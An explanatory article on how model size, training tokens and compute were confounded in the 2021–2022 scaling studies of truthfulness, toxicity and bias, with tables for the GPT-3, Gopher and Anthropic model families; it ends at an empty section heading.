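# Model size, training tokens and compute in the alignment scaling studies of 2021–2022

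## Parameters, tokens and compute, and why every GPT-3 size saw 300 billion tokens

Alignment scaling studies measure how some property of a language model's behaviour, such as its truthfulness or its tendency to produce toxic text, changes as models get larger. In an early wave of these studies in 2021 and 2022, researchers ran every model in one developer's family through the same test and plotted the scores against the number of parameters. They took a rising line as a sign that size improved the property, and a falling line as a sign of the opposite. These trends mattered because developers were making their largest models several times bigger every year or so.

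Parameter count was an obvious choice for the horizontal axis, since it was usually in the model's name. But in most of these families, the developer had trained every model on the same amount of text, so the larger models used more compute and had less training text per parameter. A slope in the plot could come from differences in parameter count, compute, text per parameter, or some combination of these. Distinguishing them requires a few exact definitions.

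### The quantities

A language model is a neural network that, given a passage of text, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in its collection of web pages. At that rate, 300 billion tokens is a little over 200 billion words.

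The **parameter count**, N, is the number of weights in the network, the values that training adjusts. "Model size" here means N. Papers differ slightly in how they count parameters. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while OpenAI's published sizes for its GPT-3 models include them. Leaving them out reduces the smallest GPT-3 model from 125 million parameters to about 85 million but barely changes the count for the largest.

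**Training tokens**, D, are the tokens a model processes during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it.

**Loss** is the average error of those predictions. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the mean of these errors over a large body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. A lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (8 in this example). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a metric that AI developers could share when setting safety standards, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's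 own loss curve and a list of drawbacks.

A model achieves a low loss by predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes and insults, so a low loss does not make it truthful or polite. Researchers therefore use separate **alignment metrics**, which measure properties such as truthfulness, toxicity, bias or helpfulness rather than general ability.

**Training compute**, C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on pretraining, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

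$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, the network uses each of its N parameters in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. That makes 6N operations per token and 6ND for a run of D tokens. The rule leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares tokens with one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the omission at usually less than 10% of the total. For the largest GPT-3 model, the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. The paper also gives this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. *On the Origin of Algorithmic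 Progress in AI* (2025) still uses the rule to reconstruct what the 2020 scaling work recommended.

The last quantity is **tokens per parameter**, D divided by N, which measures how long a model trained for its size. Models trained with similar compute can differ greatly in this ratio. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model from Facebook, has 355 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues count 2 trillion training tokens for it. OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion. Each took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, but RoBERTa-Large had about 5,600 tokens per parameter and the GPT-3 model about 113.

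### Three invented models

A **size sweep** is a set of models of different parameter counts from one developer, tested on the same measure. If every model in it had the same number of training tokens, it is a **fixed-token sweep**. Suppose a developer trains three models on 100 billion tokens each and then gives them a test of truthfulness:

| Model | N | D | C (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter | Truthful answers |
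|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 | 40% |
| Medium | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 10 | 35% |
| Large | 100 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1 | 30% |

The scores drop five points for every tenfold increase in parameter count, N. This could suggest that larger models are less truthful, but that reading may be misleading.

Now take logarithms of the compute rule:

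$$\log C = \log N + \log(6D)$$

D is the same for all three models, so the last term is a constant, 11.78 in base ten. The values of log N are 9, 10 and 11, and the values of log C are 20.78, 21.78 and 22.78. Plotting against compute instead of size therefore changes only the numbers on the axis, while the spacing and slope stay the same. Plotting against tokens per parameter gives the mirror image of the size plot, since log(D/N) equals 11 minus log N. So "truthfulness falls with size", "truthfulness falls with compute" and "truthfulness rises with tokens per parameter" all describe the same three points.

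Statisticians call this **confounding**, which means that two or more possible causes vary together, so an analyst cannot use the data to separate their effects. Confounding is often partial, and the analyst can then partly separate the effects by adjusting for the unwanted variable. Here it is complete, because once N is known, C has no variation left to adjust for. If the developer trained twenty more models between Small and Large, all on 100 billion tokens, the line would be smoother and the estimate of its slope tighter, but the cause would be just as ambiguous.

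A fourth model trained on a different number of tokens would be more informative. With 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, it would have the same parameter count as Medium, the same compute as Large (6 × 10²²) and the same tokens per parameter as Small (100). It would score 35% if truthfulness depended only on parameter count, 30% if it depended only on compute, and 40% if it depended only on tokens per parameter. Real scores can depend on several of these at once, which makes a real trend harder to attribute, but separating the effect of size from that of tokens still requires varying the number of tokens.

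### The 2020 scaling law

Around 2020, OpenAI had reason to treat the number of training tokens as less important than the number of parameters. Its researchers had just measured how loss depends on parameters, data and compute, and had concluded that most of any additional compute should go toward adding parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all modern language models. The models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell along smooth power laws. When data was plentiful, doubling the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and this held across six orders of magnitude in N. The shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly mattered. One equation covered both size and data:

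$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The fitted values were $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$. The bracket adds two terms, one for having too few parameters and one for having too little data, and the larger term dominates. With unlimited data the second term disappears and loss depends on N alone. With limited data, extra parameters help less and less, because the data term doesn't shrink as the model grows. The exact constants depend on how the text is tokenized and have no deeper meaning. The form has lasted better than the fitted values, and *Skaling* (2026) goes back to putting both terms under a single outer exponent.

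D in this equation is the size of the dataset, and the researchers let each model go on training until its loss on unseen text stopped improving. A developer with a fixed compute budget faces a different choice. Because C is about 6ND, a model with twice the parameters can afford only half the tokens. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues turned to learning curves, which track a model's loss over the course of training, and asked which size had reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Their answer was

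$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

The two exponents add up to one, as the 6ND rule requires. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model about five and a half times larger and train it on about 1.8 times as many tokens. Those rounded figures come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). That DeepMind study overturned this allocation rule, partly by tracing it to the learning-rate schedules of the 2020 runs. Under the original exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for roughly 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, so tokens per parameter should fall almost threefold with every tenfold increase in compute.

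This lopsided split follows from the learning curves, not from the loss equation above, in which doubling the data helps about as much as doubling the parameters. Large models reached a given loss with fewer tokens, while the benefit of further training steps shrank quickly for models of any size. Kaplan and colleagues therefore concluded that the best use of a budget was to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10% above its eventual final value, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Compared with the more usual practice of training to within 2% of the final value, their method used 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

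The overfitting results in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also imply that the data a model needs should grow as $C^{0.54}$, twice the exponent in the paper's allocation rule, so the two predictions must conflict at some budget. The paper estimates that this happens near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and judges that point to be still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published the same year, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that margin of error.

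### Eight sizes on 300 billion tokens

All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, whose list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model and data size. Brown and colleagues write that, based on the earlier analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". T5, a Google model family from the previous year, was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and its largest model had 11 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on less than a third as many tokens.

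The figure of 300 billion tokens is consistent with the rule. Kaplan and colleagues print their token formula in two places, with constants that differ by a factor of two, and the formula also needs an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). Depending on how it is read, it gives roughly 150 to 340 billion tokens for a budget of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The matching formula for model size gives 300 to 500 billion parameters. By the standards of 2020, GPT-3 was if anything rather small for its budget and had plenty of data.

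OpenAI trained seven smaller models alongside it and gave every one of them the same 300 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | C (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 300 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 300 billion | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 843 |
| 760 million | 300 billion | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 395 |
| 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 227 |
| 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 113 |
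| 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 45 |
| 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 23 |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.7 |

The real numbers follow the same pattern as the invented example. From the first row to the last, parameters and compute both rise by a factor of 1,400, while tokens per parameter fall by the same factor.

The allocation rule doesn't explain why the smaller models also saw 300 billion tokens. If N grows as $C^{0.73}$ and D as $C^{0.27}$, then D should grow as about $N^{0.37}$ along the series, and a developer who gave the largest model 300 billion tokens would have given the smallest only about 20 billion. Earlier work had suggested that, with enough training data, loss should follow a smooth power law in model size, and Brown and colleagues explain that "training models of many different sizes allows us to test this hypothesis", both for loss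 and for practical language tasks. Training every model on the same ample amount of text is the straightforward way to measure the effect of parameter count.

How adequate 300 billion tokens was depended on the size of the model. In the 2020 loss equation, the data term is 60 for every GPT-3 size, because all of them were trained on the same number of tokens. The parameter term is about 20,000 for the smallest model and 78 for the largest. By this estimate, the 125-million-parameter model would have gained almost nothing from more text, whereas limited data raised the 175-billion-parameter model's loss almost as much as limited size did. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the amount of data at which overfitting becomes negligible, and for 175 billion parameters it gives about a trillion tokens. These are long extrapolations from models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Even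 so, the condition "with enough training data" held much better for the smallest GPT-3 models than for the largest, as OpenAI's own equations implied in 2020.

Still, fixing the token count meant that differences between the models could not come from one having trained on text that another had not. Every model used the same mixture of 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest books and English Wikipedia. Because OpenAI sampled the better sources more heavily, each model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the web pages. If a smaller model had trained on fewer tokens, it would have made fewer passes over Wikipedia, which might have explained a difference in its answers to factual questions.

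The models also shared a learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers normally lower it as training goes on. For every size, OpenAI lowered it over the first 260 billion tokens and then held it at a tenth of its peak, so all eight models come from completed training runs. The peak learning rate and batch size did change with model size. The largest model's peak learning rate was a tenth of the smallest's, and its batch was more than six times larger, at 3.2 million tokens against half a million. The smallest model therefore went through about 600,000 updates and the largest only about 100,000. Both changes follow standard practice for large models, but they are two more ways in which the small and large models differ.

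The smaller models also added little to the compute OpenAI needed for the largest one, and they could use the data already assembled for it. By the GPT-3 paper's figures, the seven smaller models together took about 515 petaflop/s-days, some 14% of what the largest took. Training every size on several token counts would have taken far more compute, especially at the largest size, where a single extra run would have needed about as much as the original.

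Later developers also trained every model size on the same number of tokens, with tighter controls. *Pythia* (2023) describes a public suite of models in which every size saw the same text in the same order, which OpenAI's paper does not report for GPT-3. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) chose that suite because its models differ only in parameter count, which it says "enables clean isolation of scale effects". The design rules out differences in the text as an explanation, but it does not separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of compute or tokens per parameter. The word "scale" obscures this because it can mean any of the three.

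Other labs also trained large models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list that figure for both AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Brown and colleagues were among the first to run an alignment metric along such a sweep. They tested their models on Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" is the advisor or the advisee. Models that rely on stereotypes about who holds which job get some of these wrong. The 175-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy, 64.17%. It was also the only one to do better with female than with male pronouns where the pronoun referred to the person named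 by occupation, at 81.7% against 76.7%; the 13-billion-parameter model scored 60% on both. The paper calls this preliminary evidence that "the larger models are more robust than smaller models". Parameter count and compute both rose more than thirteenfold between those two models, while tokens per parameter fell from 23 to 1.7.

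## The 2021 size trends in truthfulness, toxicity and helpfulness

Between September and December 2021, three groups of researchers ran alignment metrics on families of models and found that larger models did better on some metrics and worse on others. Larger models mostly did worse on a new test of truthfulness, but DeepMind's models improved with size on a multiple-choice version. When given toxic text to continue, larger models wrote more toxic text, but a prompt that set a polite tone removed that trend. People also tended to prefer the larger models as assistants.

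### Truthfulness in four model families

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) expected larger models to do worse on some questions and wrote *TruthfulQA* to test this. A model sometimes states a falsehood because it has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. But people also write many false things, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and a good predictor of human writing will give those words a high probability. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood. As loss falls, a model should get better at multiplication but also repeat more superstitions. They call it inverse scaling when performance worsens as models get larger.

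The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The three researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, without trying them on the model first.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "I have no comment" is truthful, and so is a true remark that misses the point. A model that declined every question would score 100% for truthfulness, so the researchers also marked whether each answer was informative. They did the marking themselves, without seeing which model had written each answer. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a preset score between 0 and 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as truthful. Most models received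 the same prompt, six trivia questions with their answers, placed before the test question. UnifiedQA, which its developers had already fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) for question answering, received no prompt.

| Family | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
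| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
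| UnifiedQA | 220 million | 56.9% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 770 million | 49.7% | 62.3% | 12.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% |

In three of the four families, the largest model gave the fewest true answers, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The exception was UnifiedQA, where the 770-million-parameter model gave the fewest. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94%.

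Lin and colleagues give no training-token counts. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens at every size. UnifiedQA was fine-tuned from Google's T5, which had been pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. The paper doesn't specify whether the larger GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/J models were trained on the same number of tokens as the smaller ones, so it is unclear whether its plots for those families hold token count fixed.

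GPT-Neo/J is also hard to use as evidence of a size trend, because it combines models from two projects with separate code. The three smaller models are GPT-Neo, and the 6-billion-parameter one is GPT-J. The share of true answers goes from 43.6% to 40.0% across the GPT-Neo sizes, and then drops to 26.8% for GPT-J. Most of the fall is between the largest GPT-Neo model and GPT-J, so any difference in how the two groups trained their models could have contributed to it.

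The table also shows that all of GPT-3's decline in truthfulness comes from small models giving fewer answers that could be wrong. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model in the test answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The 6.7-billion-parameter model said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Subtracting the last column from the "true" column gives the share of answers that were true but uninformative. This share fell from 22.8% for the smallest model to 2.2% for the largest, while the share that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

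The trend is still not harmless, because by the same arithmetic the share of answers that were informative but false rose from 58.5% to 79.4%, and those are the answers likely to mislead people. But the drop in truthfulness reflects a change in how often the models gave informative answers at least as much as a change in how often those answers were true.

In multiple choice, models can't avoid the question this way. Lin and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a set of true and false reference answers, and scored the model by the share that went to the true ones. Larger models still did worse, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 12% less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo. However, no model did significantly better than random guessing.

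Another worry is that larger models did worse only because the questions were selected to defeat the largest GPT-3 model. To check this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched a misconception, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Every model family improved with size on these controls. The researchers also paraphrased the original questions, which barely changed the scores. GPT-Neo/J showed a similar decline with size even though the questions weren't filtered against it, which would be surprising if they only exploited a quirk of GPT-3.

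However, question selection did affect the result for the largest GPT-3 model. On the 380 questions that the researchers had not tried out first, the average truth scores from the smallest model to the largest were 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284. The largest model scored higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter one but lower than the two smallest. Truthfulness still fell overall with size, but the final drop in the headline results depends on the filtered questions.

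Prompting affected truthfulness much more than model size did. The 175-billion-parameter model gave true answers 58.1% of the time with a "helpful" prompt, in which a professor is told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With a "harmful" prompt written in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, it gave true answers 12.5% of the time. This gap is nearly three times the one between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models under the standard prompt. Much of the gain from the helpful prompt again came from declining to answer, since only 21.4% of the answers were both true and informative.

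Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models are less truthful because they "are better at learning the training distribution". In their explanation, the falsehoods come from imitating the training text closely, and a lower loss means closer imitation. Scaling laws predict that larger models will have lower loss, but training on more text also lowers it. Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that making GPT-3 or GPT-J five times bigger would improve the scores much, and put more hope in prompts and fine-tuning.

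### DeepMind's Gopher family

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested six DeepMind models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, the largest of which is called Gopher. DeepMind trained each model on 300 billion tokens from MassiveText, its collection of web pages, books, news and code. Gopher is 39 times the size of the second-largest model, which has 7.1 billion parameters, so the evidence for any change between those two sizes comes from Gopher alone.

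The researchers wrote that because the models shared a dataset and a token count, comparing them would "isolate the effect of scaling parameters and training compute". They did not try to separate these two quantities. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the variable less precisely, as "scale" or "model size".

The toxicity test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence-length snippets from English web text. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 snippets, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the results. It counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that people would probably leave the conversation. More toxic snippets led to more toxic continuations, and this effect was stronger in larger models, levelling off at around 7.1 billion parameters. Without a snippet, toxicity was low, slightly below that of the training data, and did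 not rise with model size.

So the larger Gopher models had a stronger tendency to match the tone of the text they were continuing, rather than a stronger general tendency toward rudeness. Rae and colleagues interpret the result similarly, but they credit parameters alone, writing that "more parameters increase the model's ability to respond like-for-like". The experiment doesn't rule out compute as an explanation, as they acknowledge earlier in the paper.

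The larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments. Given 20 labelled examples, the 280-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of about 0.76, while the smaller models scored about 0.5 or below. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers then tested the models as chat partners. They began each conversation with a prompt telling the model to be respectful, polite and inclusive, and they adapted the toxic snippets into questions from a user. Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters on, it tended to fall slightly, except for the most toxic questions. The researchers suggest that larger models may take better account of the prompt. The test items changed along with the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, but these small changes were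 enough to remove the upward trend.

Measures of bias gave no single direction either:

- **Gender and occupation.** The researchers compared how probable male and female words were after phrases such as "The nurse was a". They found no consistent relationship with size, and changing "was" to "is" altered the result.
- **Winogender.** Accuracy in working out whom a pronoun refers to rose with size, as it had for GPT-3. It stayed considerably lower on sentences that go against occupational stereotypes, and on those it differed between male and female pronouns.
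- **Sentiment.** The tone of text about different countries and occupations showed no clear trend. For some races and religions it became slightly more negative as models grew.
- **Dialect.** Every model predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

Gopher's TruthfulQA result was the surprise. Rae and colleagues used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer among 2 to 13 options, where random guessing scores 22.6%. They tried several formats, since they suspected that format might explain why their trend differed from the earlier one:

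| Parameters | Original prompt, options not shown | DeepMind prompt, options not shown | DeepMind prompt, options shown | Options shown, ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5% | 20.4% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| 280 billion | 27.3% | 25.3% | 29.5% | 43.7% |

Scores rise with size in every column, including the one that copies Lin and colleagues' setup. In that column, scores start at chance and rise by less than five percentage points over a 200-fold increase in parameters. The jump to 43.7% is much more impressive, but it required ten worked examples and a visible list of options, and the 7.1-billion-parameter model barely improved with the same help. The last column may best demonstrate the largest model's ability to learn a multiple-choice task from examples.

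Rae and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference from GPT-3. MassiveText might be more representative, so that the benefits of scale show up earlier. The difference might also arise because Lin and colleagues selected their questions to target the largest GPT-3 model, or because of the format. Rae and colleagues also conjecture that many of the other model families would have turned upward at larger sizes. They could not test this with their own six models, and said that results from other large models would settle it.

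Accuracy on some related multiple-choice tasks rose steeply with model size. On an "alignment questionnaire" from BIG-bench, a shared collection of language-model tests, accuracy with five examples rose from 16.2% at 44 million parameters to 42.9% at 7.1 billion and 79.2% at 280 billion. Accuracy on a BIG-bench task about common misconceptions rose less, from 47.9% to 61.7%, with a dip to 40.2% at an intermediate size.

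### Anthropic's assistant models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Anthropic trained each model on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of them Python code, without repeating any text. This sweep also keeps the number of training tokens fixed, and its model sizes are much more evenly spaced than Gopher's.

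"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) tested how far a prompt alone could make a language model "helpful, honest, and harmless". The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The assistant never refuses a harmful request in these conversations. The paper also tested context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it would have made with it.

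Their main test consisted of about 200 pairs of responses, some 50 for each of the three qualities and 50 others. A model scored a point if it favoured the better response. To stop length from deciding the matter, they ranked responses by how much the question raised their probability:

$$I(a,q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

where q is the question and a the response. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, and the prompt improved both the scores and their rise with size. Harmlessness improved as well, although the prompt contained no example of an assistant turning down a harmful request.

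Askell and colleagues say they made no effort to separate alignment from capability in these questions, which seriously limits what can be concluded from the slope. Their honesty items, for instance, partly measure whether a model knows the right answer. The researchers found it a bit ironic that the models did best on honesty, since the same models made things up in conversation.

Human judgments showed a similar trend up to 13 billion parameters. Contractors made about 6,000 comparisons, chatting with two prompted models at a time and picking the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attribute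 the plateau to contractors working quickly and missing the differences between the two best models. They may be right, but the scores would look the same if the larger model were no better as an assistant.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" measured toxicity on 1,000 snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, half toxic and half non-toxic, using a different automatic classifier from DeepMind's. Without the prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size for both kinds of snippet. The prompt and context distillation each lowered it for non-toxic snippets. For toxic snippets, the reduction grew with size and became substantial only in the two largest models, so toxicity now seemed to fall as models grew. The prompted models had an extra advantage because each snippet came with an explicit request for a non-toxic completion. Two other common summaries of the scores,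 the worst of 25 continuations and the chance that at least one passes a threshold, did not change smoothly with size.

On TruthfulQA, context distillation slightly improved the largest models in multiple choice. The first version of Anthropic's paper used a non-standard form of the task, which the researchers corrected after Lin and colleagues pointed it out. Lin and colleagues note in an appendix on newer models that, without distillation, Anthropic's models showed the same inverse scaling as GPT-3. The distilled models' scores began to rise at large sizes, though very slowly, as did those of Gopher and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences. Extrapolating from InstructGPT's scores, Lin and colleagues calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would still score only 48%, though they warn against trusting a line fitted to three points.

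On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models do markedly worse, and Askell and colleagues presume that it confused them. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better with it. These were versions that Anthropic had trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Python. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt.

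The researchers concluded that "behavioral alignment tends to improve with model size". The evidence for this is strongest for models given the prompt. Without it, larger models were more toxic and less truthful, and improved only on the helpful-honest-harmless comparisons. The researchers explain the benefit of prompting by suggesting that larger models learn better from the text in their context, and so adopt the assistant's character more readily.

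Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, returned to the toxicity of Anthropic's models in February 2022. They used the same kind of test but summarised it with a regression:

$$\text{toxicity} = \beta_{\text{size}} + \gamma \times (\text{toxic snippet}) + \text{error}$$

The regression gives each model size its own coefficient, β, and uses γ to account for the effect of continuing a toxic snippet. The size coefficients rose smoothly and significantly. The regression makes the trend easier to see but adds little independent evidence, because the models and snippets came from the same sources as before. It controls only for the snippet, and it could not have controlled for training tokens because every model was trained on 400 billion.

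Ganguli and colleagues also found a bias that grew with model size, whereas DeepMind had mostly found no such trend. They gave the models a short description of a defendant in Florida, along with 50 examples, and asked whether the defendant would reoffend. At about 12 billion parameters, the false alarm rate for Black defendants began to exceed the rate for white defendants. When the description included race, the ratio of the two rates reached 2.21 in the largest model, compared with 1.92 for COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring system. The ratio of accuracies between the two groups showed no clear trend with size.

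### What the researchers said about training length

None of the explanations above includes how long the models trained relative to their size. Lin and colleagues pointed to closer imitation of the training text, Askell and colleagues to better learning from the prompt, and Rae and colleagues to parameters and training compute.

Ganguli and colleagues came closest. In discussing loss, they list model size, dataset size and training duration as three ingredients, and add that too little of any one limits the gains from the others. But when they discuss toxicity, they describe it as increasing with model size.

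The table below gives the training tokens and compute for every size in the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic families. Compute for Gopher is calculated as 6ND. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion tokens for the largest Gopher model instead of 300 billion, which would raise its compute to 5.46 × 10²³ FLOPs and its tokens per parameter to 1.2. Anthropic's parameter counts leave out embedding weights. The smallest model has about 34 million of these (512 for each of 65,536 possible tokens) on top of its 13 million other parameters, so including them would cut its tokens per parameter from 31,000 to about 8,600. At 52 billion parameters, the difference is about 1%.

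| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | C (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 125 million | 300 billion | 2,400 | 2.25 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 300 billion | 843 | 6.41 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 760 million | 300 billion | 395 | 1.37 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 227 | 2.38 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 113 | 4.77 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 45 | 1.20 × 10²² |
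| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 300 billion | 23 | 2.31 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 44 million | 300 billion | 6,800 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gopher | 117 million | 300 billion | 2,600 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Gopher | 417 million | 300 billion | 719 | 7.51 × 10²⁰ |
| Gopher | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 214 | 2.52 × 10²¹ |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 42 | 1.28 × 10²² |
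| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10²³ |
| Anthropic | 13 million | 400 billion | 31,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Anthropic | 42 million | 400 billion | 9,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Anthropic | 197 million | 400 billion | 2,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Anthropic | 810 million | 400 billion | 494 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Anthropic | 2.7 billion | 400 billion | 148 | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| Anthropic | 13 billion | 400 billion | 31 | 3.0 × 10²² |
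| Anthropic | 52 billion | 400 billion | 7.7 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

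## The 2022 finding that the largest models had too little training data

In March 2022, three months after the Gopher paper, DeepMind reported that Gopher and GPT-3 were too big for the compute spent on them. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would reach a lower loss for the same compute. They then built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every general test they tried.

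The estimate came from more than 400 training runs, using models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. Unlike in the fixed-token sweeps of 2021, DeepMind trained each model size for several different lengths to find which split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. A model with that split is compute-optimal, one with fewer tokens per parameter is undertrained, and one with more is overtrained. These labels only concern loss per unit of training compute. Overtraining a small model can be sensible because small models take less compute to run, and an undertrained model isn't necessarily less truthful or polite.

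### Three estimates of the best split

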